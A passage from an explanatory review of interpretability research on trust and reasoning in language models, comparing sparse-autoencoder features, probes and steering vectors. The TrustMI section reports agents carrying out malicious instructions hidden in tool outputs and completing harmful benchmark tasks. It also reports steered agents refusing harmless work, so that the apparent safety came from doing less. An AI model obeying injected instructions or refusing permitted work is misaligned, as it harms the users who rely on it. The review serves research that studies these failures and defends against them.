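The same could easily happen with trust. The word "trust" is much the same every time it appears, but situations that involve trust, such as confiding in a colleague and letting a stranger hold a ladder, can have little in common. If a model represents these situations in very different ways, a sparse autoencoder will tend to capture the word but not the situations. If their representations share one strong direction, the argument doesn't apply, and the calculation doesn't show which is the case. Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation for their experiments.

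### The case for reasoning features

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, reached the opposite conclusion about DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B, using the same dictionary that Ma and colleagues later tested. They compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with standard solutions to the same problems and chose ten words that the reasoning used far more often. These are the sort of words people use when they hesitate or change course, such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". They then gave each feature a ReasonScore:

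score = p · H^0.7 − q

Here p is the feature's share of all feature activation near the ten words (from two tokens before to three after), and q is its share everywhere else. H measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 to 1. A feature that responds to only one word has an H of 0, so it can't get a positive score. One that responds equally to two has an H of 0.30, and 43% of its p counts toward the score. The score therefore filters out single-word detectors well, but a feature that detects all ten words would score very well.

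Galichin and colleagues examined the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and kept 46, which they interpret as representing uncertainty, exploration and reflection. They turned up each one to see how it affected accuracy on 500 maths problems. Nine features raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 lowered it slightly or not at all, and eight lowered it by up to 4 points.

They tested the nine best features, and one that shortened the reasoning, on further benchmarks. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, where one feature raised accuracy from 53.3% to 66.7%. That is only four more problems, and it is the result for the best of several features. Another feature made the reasoning up to 20.5% longer and raised accuracy less.

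Ma and colleagues' own steering study was smaller and used Gemma 3 12B. They amplified three of their top candidate features, one at a time, at the same relative strength.

| Feature turned up | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Their abstract describes the changes as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with drops of 24 and 18 points on GPQA. Two of the scores are below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions, so the steering probably damaged the model's ability to answer at all. These scores are weak evidence about whether the features represent reasoning, and they don't contradict the gains in the DeepSeek model.

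The gains don't show that the feature represents reasoning either. Ma and colleagues argue that a feature that only makes "wait" more likely would lead the model to check its work more often, which could improve its answers. The "green" feature that seemed to promote cooperation had the same problem.

Galichin and colleagues have better evidence from tracing when the features emerge. They trained a dictionary on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary text, then continued the training with reasoning text, the reasoning model, or both. None of the 46 features had a close match at the start or after switching only the model. Switching only the text produced close matches for just 4% of them, while switching both produced matches for 51 to 60%. A feature that only detected the word "wait" should have appeared once the ordinary model was given text full of that word.

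However, the 46 features came from a dictionary trained on the reasoning model, and half of the dictionary's training data was reasoning text, so the last stage was always likely to match best. The researchers also acknowledge that fine-tuning may have rotated a feature's direction without changing its meaning.

The obvious next step is to test the 46 features with the word insertions and the counterexample search. Ma and colleagues tested features from the same dictionary, but they chose them by Cohen's d, so the two sets may barely overlap. The 46 would probably do badly on the word insertions, because Galichin and colleagues selected them for their activity near particular words. Trust features selected for their activity near "trust", "rely" and "depend" would have the same problem.

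### Turning up an "AI self-disclaimer"

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, criticise the usual practice of checking a label by steering with one feature at one strength. They tried a range of strengths, steered with features alone and together, and compared the results with those from steering along random directions.

They started with Qwen3 1.7B, a small chat model that tends to talk about consciousness when asked what fascinates it. They looked for features that were more active on these answers than on its other answers, including recipes and car repair instructions. One such feature, number 26221, had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because its top examples often began with a denial of personal thoughts or emotions.

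If the label describes the feature's effect, turning up the feature should produce more disclaimers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked Qwen eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", 12 times at each strength. For scale, an average activation at this layer has a length of about 1,577.

| Steering strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Variety of vocabulary, compared with no steering | Answers without heavy repetition |
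|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 0.58 | 29% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 | 90% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 1.00 | 93% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1000 | 0% | 0.16 | 0% |

Disclaimers became rarer in both directions. At +500, Qwen often adopted a contemplative voice instead, describing itself in one answer as "deep in contemplation and introspection". At +1000 it did little but repeat itself, so the drop to 0% mostly reflects broken text. Even at +500, 84 of the 96 answers were heavily repetitive.

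A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. Turning down feature 3997 reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and increased the share of answers in which Gemma spoke as "we" from 5.6% to 100%. Its vocabulary stayed almost as varied as usual. The label is partly right, since turning down a disclaimer feature ought to reduce disclaimers, but it gives no reason to expect the change to "we".

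The Qwen result may show only that one label was poor. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave the feature's top examples to two separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7. Both described introspective reflection, and neither mentioned disclaimers. With that label, the contemplative voice is unsurprising. When Claude saw the steered answers instead, it added that the contemplation was applied "indiscriminately to any topic". The top examples could not have shown this, because they were all answers to introspective questions.

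The experiment also exposed a weakness in how researchers check steered text. The usual software checks for very short answers and for immediate repetition of words or characters. It flagged none of the answers at +500, because Qwen was repeating whole phrases. Measuring how well the unsteered model predicts the text is even less reliable, because repeated phrases are easy to predict, while a real change of style is hard to predict.

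Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened 50 Qwen features, using 12,000 answers and a rule they had fixed in advance. The rule flagged one feature, but steering it produced strings of words and commas, so they found no further clean switch. This does not show that such switches are rare, because Qwen's text was already repetitive at strengths high enough to change its style. The rule also tested for a fall in the feature's typical vocabulary, but the contemplative switch in feature 26221 increased the use of that vocabulary, so the screen missed the case that had inspired it.

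### Suppressing three features at once

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also combined feature 26221 with two others, labelled philosophy of mind and wonder. Recipes and instructions for changing a tyre stayed intact when any one of the three was turned down by 500, but were ruined when all three were. One recipe was titled "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and listed its main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+". Perhaps each feature can make up for the loss of another, but not when all three are suppressed.

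A duller explanation is that three pushes add up to a bigger push. The length of the sum of three arrows of length one depends on the overlaps (cosines) between them:

√(3 + 2(−0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)) = 1.91

Turning all three down by 500 therefore moves the activation by about 955, nearly as far as turning one down by 1,000. To allow for this, the researchers also steered with 50 random directions at a strength of −1,000 and counted the answers that had meaningless codes in place of content. There were 7 such answers in 72 with all three features turned down, 6 in 2,400 with the random directions, and 1 in 90 with the philosophy feature alone at −1,000.

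The size of the push can't explain the codes. But the software searched for the kind of code that the three features had produced, which biases the comparison in their favour. By the usual test for broken text, 8.5% of answers failed with the random directions, compared with 4.2% with the three features. Suppressing five other sets of three features, matched for length, produced no codes in 360 answers but broke between 8% and 54% of them. The original three features therefore cause an unusual kind of damage, but not an unusual amount.

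The results on Llama 3.1 8B were mixed as well. Suppressing three features broke 20.8% of the answers to unrelated questions, and random directions of the same length broke none. Suppressing one feature equally hard broke 12.5%, which is too close to 20.8% to show that the combination of features matters.

So several trust features together might still change play in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though feature 7445 did not.

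### Does a readable label predict useful steering?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models. They gave each one a score for how well a language model could use its features' labels to predict activity, and another for steering. The steering score combined how well the output expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ:

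τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked in opposite ways) / all pairs

The result was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the more readable of two dictionaries was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much turning them up changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering scores by 52.5% on average over Arad and colleagues' earlier method, which also selects features by their effect on the output. Among the selected features, the link between readability and steering disappeared. The study compares whole dictionaries, so it can't show whether a readable trust feature will steer better than one that is hard to read from the same dictionary.

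A feature can also have a clear meaning and a real effect that varies with context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed single features from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and compared how the scores for all possible next tokens changed. They distinguish value-like features, which are tied to fixed information such as the country a city is in, from pointer-like features, which help with an operation such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. A pointer-like feature can do the same job every time but favour different words, because the word to copy changes.

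Few features of either kind had an effect that always pointed in the same direction. The effects of value-like features more often fell into a small number of directions, while those of pointer-like features were mostly scattered.

Trusting behaviour may well be pointer-like. If a model trusts someone, it should become more likely to answer "mat" when that person says the key is under the mat, and "shelf" when they say it is on the shelf. A feature that made the model rely on other people's statements could therefore be very important to trust without promoting any particular word. Neither the lists of promoted tokens on Neuronpedia nor an experiment that measured only the choice between "green" and "blue" would reveal it.

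### An activation test for trust

To test whether a trust feature activates on mentions of trust or on situations that involve it, a researcher needs texts that contain only one of the two. It is best to write four versions of each story, with trust mentioned or not and involved or not, so that the characters and vocabulary stay as similar as possible.

| | The lake | The flatmate |
|---|---|---|
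| Names trust, doesn't involve it | "Nadia can't swim. She watches the instructor cross the lake, which a wildlife trust owns." | "Ivo tells his new flatmate the opening hours of the hospital trust." |
| Involves trust, doesn't name it | "Nadia can't swim. She lets the instructor tow her across the lake." | "Ivo tells his new flatmate the code to his safe." |
| Both | "Nadia can't swim. She trusts the instructor to tow her across the lake." | "Ivo trusts his new flatmate with the code to his safe." |
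| Neither | "Nadia can't swim. She watches the instructor cross the lake." | "Ivo tells his new flatmate the opening hours of the hospital." |

The researcher should measure the feature at the end of each text, when the model has read who is relying on whom. A feature that represents this situation should still be active at that point. Ma and colleagues instead used the feature's highest strength anywhere in a passage, so a spike on an inserted word was enough for the feature to count as active.

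Suppose a feature's strengths, in the order of the table's rows, are 8, 1, 9 and 0. Naming trust raises the average from 0.5 to 8.5, while involving trust raises it only from 4 to 5, so this feature responds mostly to the word. A few extra texts should discuss trust without using the word or describing anyone at risk, to separate the topic of trust from situations that involve it.

The most important comparison is between the version of each story that involves trust without naming it and the version that neither involves nor names it. A feature unrelated to trust would be stronger on the trusting version in 26 or more of 40 stories only about 4% of the time. If the feature was the best of many candidates, it has to be tested again on new stories.

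If a feature passes, the researcher should then run a search for counterexamples like Gemini's, with two changes. People should check that each paraphrase still involves trust, because a model can easily drop the risk when it rewords a passage. The researcher should also report what share of the attempts succeeded, alongside the share for a feature whose meaning is already known, because three successes would be strong evidence against the feature's name if there were six attempts but might not be if there were 50.

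### A steering test for trust

For steering, the texts have to end in a decision, and the trusting answer should take a different form each time. These would do:

- **Involves trust, doesn't name it:** "You have $100. Whatever you send to the other player triples, and they choose how much to return. How much do you send?"
- **Involves trust, doesn't name it:** "A stranger says the bridge ahead has collapsed. The other road takes an hour longer. Do you take the other road?"
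- **Names trust, doesn't involve it:** "A charitable trust keeps $100 in two accounts of its own. How much should be in the first?"

The bridge question should also be asked as "Do you drive on?", so that the trusting answer is "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. A feature that just makes the model agreeable will then make "yes" more likely in both versions. The question about the charity's accounts is a control because, like a question about dividing flour between two bowls, it involves nobody to trust.

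The researcher should ask each question while steering with the trust feature alone, with a group of related features such as reliability and good faith, and with random directions, each at several positive and negative strengths. The total vector added must have the same length in every case. Three unit vectors at right angles add up to a vector of length √3, so if the single feature gets a strength of 6, each feature in a group of three should get about 3.5.

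Nineteen random directions are enough for a basic check, because a trust feature no better than a random direction would have the largest effect of the 20 only one time in 20. The comparison should use strengths at which the model can still write a recipe and its vocabulary is about as varied as usual. The researcher should set these limits before looking at the decisions. For each decision, the researcher should also separately ask the model what it expects the other person to do, as in the trust game.

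A feature that passes only the activation test could still be useful for monitoring what a model reads. One that passes only the steering test might be useful for changing the model's behaviour, but "trust" would be a misleading label for the texts that activate it. Neither test needs much computing power. Ma and colleagues needed about three hours on one graphics processor for each combination of model, layer and dataset, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran all their experiments on a laptop.

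## Trust directions built from labelled examples

A researcher who has written 40 sets of stories to test a trust feature can also use them to build a trust direction without a sparse autoencoder. The researcher sorts the stories into those that involve trust and those that don't, records the model's activations on each, and computes a direction that separates the two groups. This avoids having to search through features or guess a label. But if the groups also differ in something else, such as how pleasant the characters are, the direction will also reflect that difference.

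### Averages and classifiers

The simplest method is the difference of means:

w = (mean activation on trust examples) − (mean activation on the other examples)

The other common method is to train a probe. It turns an activation h into a probability that trust is present:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, where y is 1 for a trust example and 0 for any other:

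−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Both methods produce a direction w, but not always the same one. In this invented example, trust adds 1 to the first number of an activation, while formal writing adds 3 to both numbers and informal writing subtracts 3 from both.

| Text | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, formal | (4, 3) | 4 | 1 |
| Trust, informal | (−2, −3) | −2 | 1 |
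| No trust, formal | (3, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| No trust, informal | (−3, −3) | −3 | 0 |

The difference of means is (1, 0), which is exactly what trust adds. But it detects trust poorly, because the formal text without trust scores higher (3) than the informal text with trust (−2). A probe would learn the direction (1, −1), which cancels the formality and separates the texts perfectly. Steering with (1, −1) would also lower the second number, which has nothing to do with trust. A direction can therefore be good for detecting trust and bad for steering, or the reverse.

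### Five theories of trust in GPT-J

In *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026) used the difference of means to compare a language model's representation of trust with five human theories of trust. The closest matches were one by Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone and one by Stephen Marsh.

Marsh's 1994 theory treats trust as something a computer could calculate, the probability that the other party will act helpfully or at least harmlessly. This probability depends on the situation and changes with experience. Castelfranchi and Falcone treat trust as a state of mind made up of beliefs about the other person's competence, willingness and predictability. Suppose Ana is deciding whether to lend Ben her car. In Marsh's theory, her trust is the probability that Ben will return it undamaged, judged largely by how earlier loans went. In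 Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, she has to believe that Ben can drive, means to return the car, and will do as she expects.

Of the other three theories, the one by Roger Mayer and colleagues defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone, based on that person's ability, benevolence and integrity. Daniel McAllister's theory separates trust based on competence from trust based on emotional bonds. The theory by Harrison McKnight and colleagues is about how trust begins between people who hardly know each other.

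To build the trust vector, Debnath and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 one-line stories in which Katherine, a software engineer, trusts her colleague Alice, and 100 in which she doesn't. They ran the stories through GPT-J-6B, averaged the activations over all the tokens, subtracted one group's average from the other's, and averaged the result over the model's 28 layers. They then built vectors in the same way for concepts that the theories connect with trust, such as Alice's competence and honesty. They compared each with the trust vector by cosine similarity:

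cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

They also compared 60 vectors for emotions and attitudes with each other. Only 20% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.6, so they counted anything above 0.6 as a strong match.

| Theory | Average similarity to trust | Concepts above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi | 0.73 | 8 of 10 |
| Marsh | 0.70 | 7 of 9 |
| McAllister | 0.67 | 4 of 5 |
| McKnight | 0.66 | 5 of 6 |
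| Mayer | 0.45 | 5 of 9 |

Confidence was the single concept closest to trust, at 0.92, followed by experience at 0.90. Dependency was only 0.18, benevolence was slightly negative at −0.14, and risk was almost opposite to trust at −0.85.

### Can cosine similarity favour one theory?

Castelfranchi's lead over Marsh is too small to mean much. Removing one concept, expectation, from Marsh's list would raise its average to 0.76 and put it first. The lists are also somewhat arbitrary. The paper's summary of the theories lists reliability among Marsh's concepts, but its results for Marsh use performance instead. Using reliability would raise Marsh's average to 0.71. Castelfranchi also has the most concepts above 0.6 partly because it has the longest list. McKnight has the highest share of concepts above 0.6, at 83%.

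Mayer's low score comes largely from risk, and the stories for risk don't fit the theory. In Mayer's theory, Katherine takes a risk by relying on Alice, but in the stories she is willing to take a risk to help Alice, which is closer to self-sacrifice. Without the risk result, Mayer's average would be 0.62.

A deeper problem is that these theories are mostly about what causes trust and what trust leads to, and a cause doesn't have to resemble its effect. Ana may trust Ben because he is competent, but a model could still represent trust and competence with vectors at right angles. A high similarity between the vectors might only show that the two sets of stories have similar wording or mood.

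The similarities look suspiciously high. Two random directions in GPT-J's 4,096-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, but a fifth of all pairs here exceeded 0.6, so the vectors must have a lot in common. They may share a component for general pleasantness, since most of the positive stories describe good colleagues and most of the negative ones describe bad colleagues. If two vectors share a component three times as long as the part unique to each, and the unique parts are at right angles, their cosine is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. But pleasantness can't be the whole explanation, because the benevolence stories contrast kindness with spite and still produced a slightly negative result.

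Story length might explain more. In many language models, the activation at the first token has a much larger norm than the others, so it affects the average more in a short story than in a long one. Suppose the first token contributes 1,000 in some direction and the other tokens contribute nothing. The average is 50 for a story of 20 tokens and 40 for one of 25, a difference caused only by length. If the positive stories were shorter than the negative ones for trust and confidence but longer for risk, this alone would make the trust and confidence vectors similar and the risk vector nearly opposite to them. Debnath and colleagues don't report the lengths, but their dataset is public, so this would be easy to check.

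EleutherAI released GPT-J in 2021 as a plain text predictor, without the training that turns a model into an assistant. The results are therefore poor evidence of how current assistants represent trust. Debnath and colleagues acknowledge that testing only one model is a limitation.

### Trustworthy reviews

The shopping accounts that Yeo and colleagues used have an advantage over Katherine and Alice, because people wrote them and other people rated how trustworthy they seemed. The models were also newer: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Before training any probes, the researchers compared how active each attention head was on accounts with high and low ratings:

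Δ = mean of ‖a‖₁ on high-rated accounts − mean of ‖a‖₁ on low-rated accounts

Here ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in the head's output. The largest differences were in the final layers of Qwen, in the middle and late layers of Mistral, and spread throughout Llama. These differences are weak evidence on their own. The researchers divided each model's differences by the largest one, so some head would have a value of 1 or −1 even if the ratings were shuffled. The measure also ignores direction, so it would miss a head whose outputs for the two groups were equally large but pointed in opposite directions.

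The probes are more informative, especially alongside the fine-tuning results. Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the ratings with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| Model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Best probe on one head, before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.8% | 66.9% | 66.5% |
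| Mistral 7B | 64.8% | 66.2% | 66.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.1% | 63.3% | 61.8% |

Fine-tuning brought the models to about the level the best probes had already reached, and the same layers remained useful. This supports Yeo and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning mostly sharpens information the models already have. It also suggests that performance has a ceiling of about 67%, perhaps because readers disagree about which accounts are trustworthy.

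Still, 67% isn't far above the 55% that always answering "high" would score, since the paper's averages imply that about 55% of the test accounts had high ratings. Llama also has 1,024 attention heads to choose from, and the test set should contain about 280 accounts. If the probes on these heads all guessed randomly and independently, the best would still score about 60%. The best probes for Llama and Mistral score well above that, but Qwen's is barely above it. Probes on whole layers gave similar results, and there are far fewer layers than heads, so a fluke is less likely.

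The researchers told each model in the prompt that it was an evaluator of perceived trustworthiness and asked for a one-word answer, "high" or "low". They recorded the activations just before that answer, so they measured a judgement that the model had been asked to make. The same information might be absent when a model reads a review for some other purpose.

Yeo and colleagues also trained probes for the writers' appraisals, which are judgements about an event, such as whether it was fair or who was responsible. Fairness, certainty, the writer's own accountability and relevance to the writer's goals were among the easiest to decode, as was joy. Difficulty, control by circumstances and disgust were harder. The researchers point out that the easily decoded appraisals are central to psychological accounts of trust. But they trained a separate probe for each appraisal, so the results can't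 show that the model uses fairness to judge trustworthiness.

They also ranked the appraisals by F1, which combines precision and recall and depends heavily on how common the positive answer is. If a share s of the accounts is positive, always answering "yes" gives

F1 = 2s / (1 + s)

For s = 0.8, that is 0.89. The researchers counted the middle of the five-point scale as positive, which makes large shares more likely. Joy and fairness may therefore look easy to decode partly because most writers reported them.

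### Sentiment, politeness and topic

A reader may trust an account because it is polite, detailed or about a familiar product. A probe trained on the ratings will use any of these cues that help predict them, and its accuracy alone can't show which ones it used. Katherine and Alice have the same jobs in every story, which controls for the setting but not for how nicely they behave. The events can also differ, as in the published example for willingness, where Alice plans a team-building event in the positive story and refuses to help set up software in the negative one.

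Researchers could match the accounts by product, length and satisfaction, then see how much of the probes' accuracy remains. They could also train a classifier on word counts alone. If that classifier reached 67% accuracy too, the probes' results would be no evidence that the models represent anything more abstract than vocabulary.

### A direction for relying on the user

*TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) controlled for more of this and tested the model's own behaviour. It uses Mayer's definition of trust, with the assistant trusting the user. Claude Opus 5 wrote 2,000 conversations in which a user makes a claim that the assistant can't check, each with two helpful replies. For example, a user says they told the other volunteers to delete their copies of some code, and asks for the command to overwrite the shared version. The trusting reply gives the command, while the distrustful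 reply gives a safer version that stops if anyone has added new work.

The researchers then trained a steering vector for each layer directly on its effects. Let T be the trusting reply and D the distrustful one. The effect of adding the vectors v is

M(v) = log[P(T | v) / P(T)] − log[P(D | v) / P(D)]

Training makes M large when the vectors are added and strongly negative when they are subtracted. If adding the vectors raises T's probability from 1% to 4% and lowers D's from 1% to 0.5%, then M = log 8, or about 2.1.

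Steering could make replies to new conversations either more trusting or less trusting in all six models tested, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters. A language model judged the replies and agreed with people in 78% of 60 sampled comparisons. The vectors also affected agents that use tools. The table shows scores on two benchmarks, AgentHarm and AgentDojo. AgentHarm contains harmful tasks and harmless versions of them. AgentDojo tasks have malicious instructions hidden in what the agent's tools return.

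| Model and test | Trust turned down (−2) | No steering | Trust turned up (+2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, harmful tasks | 11.2% | 25.5% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, harmless tasks | 35.0% | 44.8% | 47.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B, harmful tasks | 1.7% | 8.4% | 21.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B, harmless tasks | 7.2% | 30.3% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, hidden instructions carried out | 7.1% | 33.6% | 37.4% |

Steering Llama toward less trust cut harmful work much more than harmless work. In OLMo, it cut both by more than three quarters, so most of the apparent safety came from the agent doing less work of any kind. In most models, weaker steering struck a better balance between reducing harmful work and preserving harmless work.

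The most convincing evidence that the vectors' effect is more than general caution comes from changing where they are applied. Lowering trust made agents less likely to follow hidden instructions when Lasnier and colleagues added the vectors to both the user's messages and the tools' output, but not when they added them only to the user's messages. In the second case, the attack success rate for Qwen3.5 9B rose from 14.3% to 21.2%. A vector that made the agent cautious about everything should have reduced attack success in both cases.

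It is still unclear whether the vectors change the model's estimate of the user or only its willingness to act on what the user says. As in the trust game, researchers could check by separately asking the steered model how likely it is that the user really told the volunteers to delete their copies.

Two directions trained for the same concept can be almost at right angles. Lasnier and colleagues used the same conversations to train one set of vectors for the user's turn and another for the assistant's reply. Both sets changed how trusting the replies were, but the cosine similarities between them ranged from −0.06 to 0.17 across the six models. The low cosine similarity that Debnath and colleagues found for dependency therefore doesn't show that GPT-J represents dependency as unrelated to trust.

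The trust vectors are nearly at right angles to directions for refusal and sycophancy, but this is not enough to show that they represent trust specifically. Lasnier and colleagues recognised this and steered with those directions too. The sycophancy direction changed most scores by less than 5 points, and the refusal direction badly damaged the models. But the researchers added these directions at one layer and the trust vectors at every layer. Adding a trust vector at a single layer had a much weaker effect than adding it at every layer, so the number of layers may explain part of the difference.

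### Simple methods against sparse autoencoders

No published study seems to have compared a trust feature with a trust direction built from examples in the same model. For other concepts, sparse autoencoders did badly in the two large evaluations that Peng and colleagues reviewed, both from early 2025. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took 500 concepts per layer from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma 2 features and generated 144 training examples for each concept. A language model scored steered answers from 0 to 2 on how well they expressed the concept, how fluent they were and how well they followed the instruction. The steering score was the harmonic mean of these three scores.

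| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Feature whose label supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means steered better, as in the toy example with formal writing. The features should have had an advantage, since the concepts came from the features' own labels. When Wu and colleagues used the examples to choose a feature instead of relying on its label, the features' detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which suggests that the labels caused much of the poor detection. Choosing features this way did not improve steering.

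A method that only counts words scored 0.914 on the detection test, so the test may not require much beyond vocabulary. Wu and colleagues say Neuronpedia's labels lean toward individual words and miss abstract concepts. A method that did well on the concepts with these labels could still do badly on an abstract concept like trust.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 existing classification tasks instead, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page. They tested whether adding probes on sparse autoencoder features to a set of five ordinary methods improved performance. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. They picked feature probes on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding these probes to the set slightly lowered average test performance.

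The researchers had expected features to help when examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should overfit less than one that uses thousands of raw numbers. On average, the features didn't help in any of these conditions. This matters for trust because good examples are hard to get and raters often disagree. Feature probes also tended to do worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example when they were in another language.

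Google DeepMind's interpretability team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after results like these. Sparse autoencoders have compared better in later work. *Steering LLMs?*, from May 2026, labelled features using Stack Exchange posts that people had tagged with topics. A feature got a tag such as "baseball" if it was active mainly on posts with that tag. The method then discarded features with little effect on the output and kept the 50 best matches. On Gemma 2 9B, steering with these features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline on several of the forums, far above the 0.239 for the difference of means but still below prompting.

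The results aren't quite comparable, because AxBench started with a random concept and tested whether each method could produce it, while the newer method keeps whichever concepts have good features. That works for someone who wants any 50 working features, but not for someone who needs a trust feature if trust isn't among the 50. The newer method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

Topics are also easier to steer than behaviour. With the alcohol feature turned up, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added advice to drink responsibly. The answer got full marks for mentioning alcohol. A model could get full marks for "trust" just by adding a paragraph about trust to every answer.

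*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. The method keeps only the features that differ most between positive and negative examples, rebuilds the activations from those, and takes the difference of means. One of the concepts tested was coordination with other AIs, which is fairly close to cooperation. In Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary steering raised the share of coordinating answers by 38 percentage points, and the filtered version raised it by 46 in the best of four settings. With 50 test prompts, that is a difference of four answers. On the same concept, filtering cut the probe's gain from 24 points to at most 12.

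### Looking for what trust comes with

Peng and colleagues argue that these benchmarks test sparse autoencoders on the wrong task. The activation an autoencoder rebuilds can't contain more information than the original, so a probe on its features starts at a disadvantage. Prompting is hard to beat at steering because developers train models to follow prompts. Neither fact matters to someone who doesn't know which concept to look for. One study they describe used features to find what makes people click on news headlines, and produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternative methods.

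An unreliable feature also does less harm when researchers use it to suggest hypotheses than when they use it as a detector. If a feature suggests that headlines about surprise get more clicks, researchers can label the headlines for surprise themselves and test the idea without the feature. But a trust detector built on an unreliable feature fails.

For trust, this suggests building the direction from examples and using features to find out what else it represents. In Yeo and colleagues' accounts, the features that differ between high and low ratings might correspond to politeness, product type or length, and researchers could then match the accounts on those properties. Features might also reveal differences that fewer people would think to check, such as the use of exact prices.

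Kantamneni and colleagues are less optimistic even about this use. They initially found sparse autoencoders promising for finding spurious patterns and faulty labels in their datasets, but simpler methods gave similar results. Peng and colleagues also accept that some researchers will care more about known concepts. A developer who wants an agent to trust its user and distrust a web page already knows the concept, and Lasnier and colleagues produced this behaviour with vectors that didn't require a sparse autoencoder.
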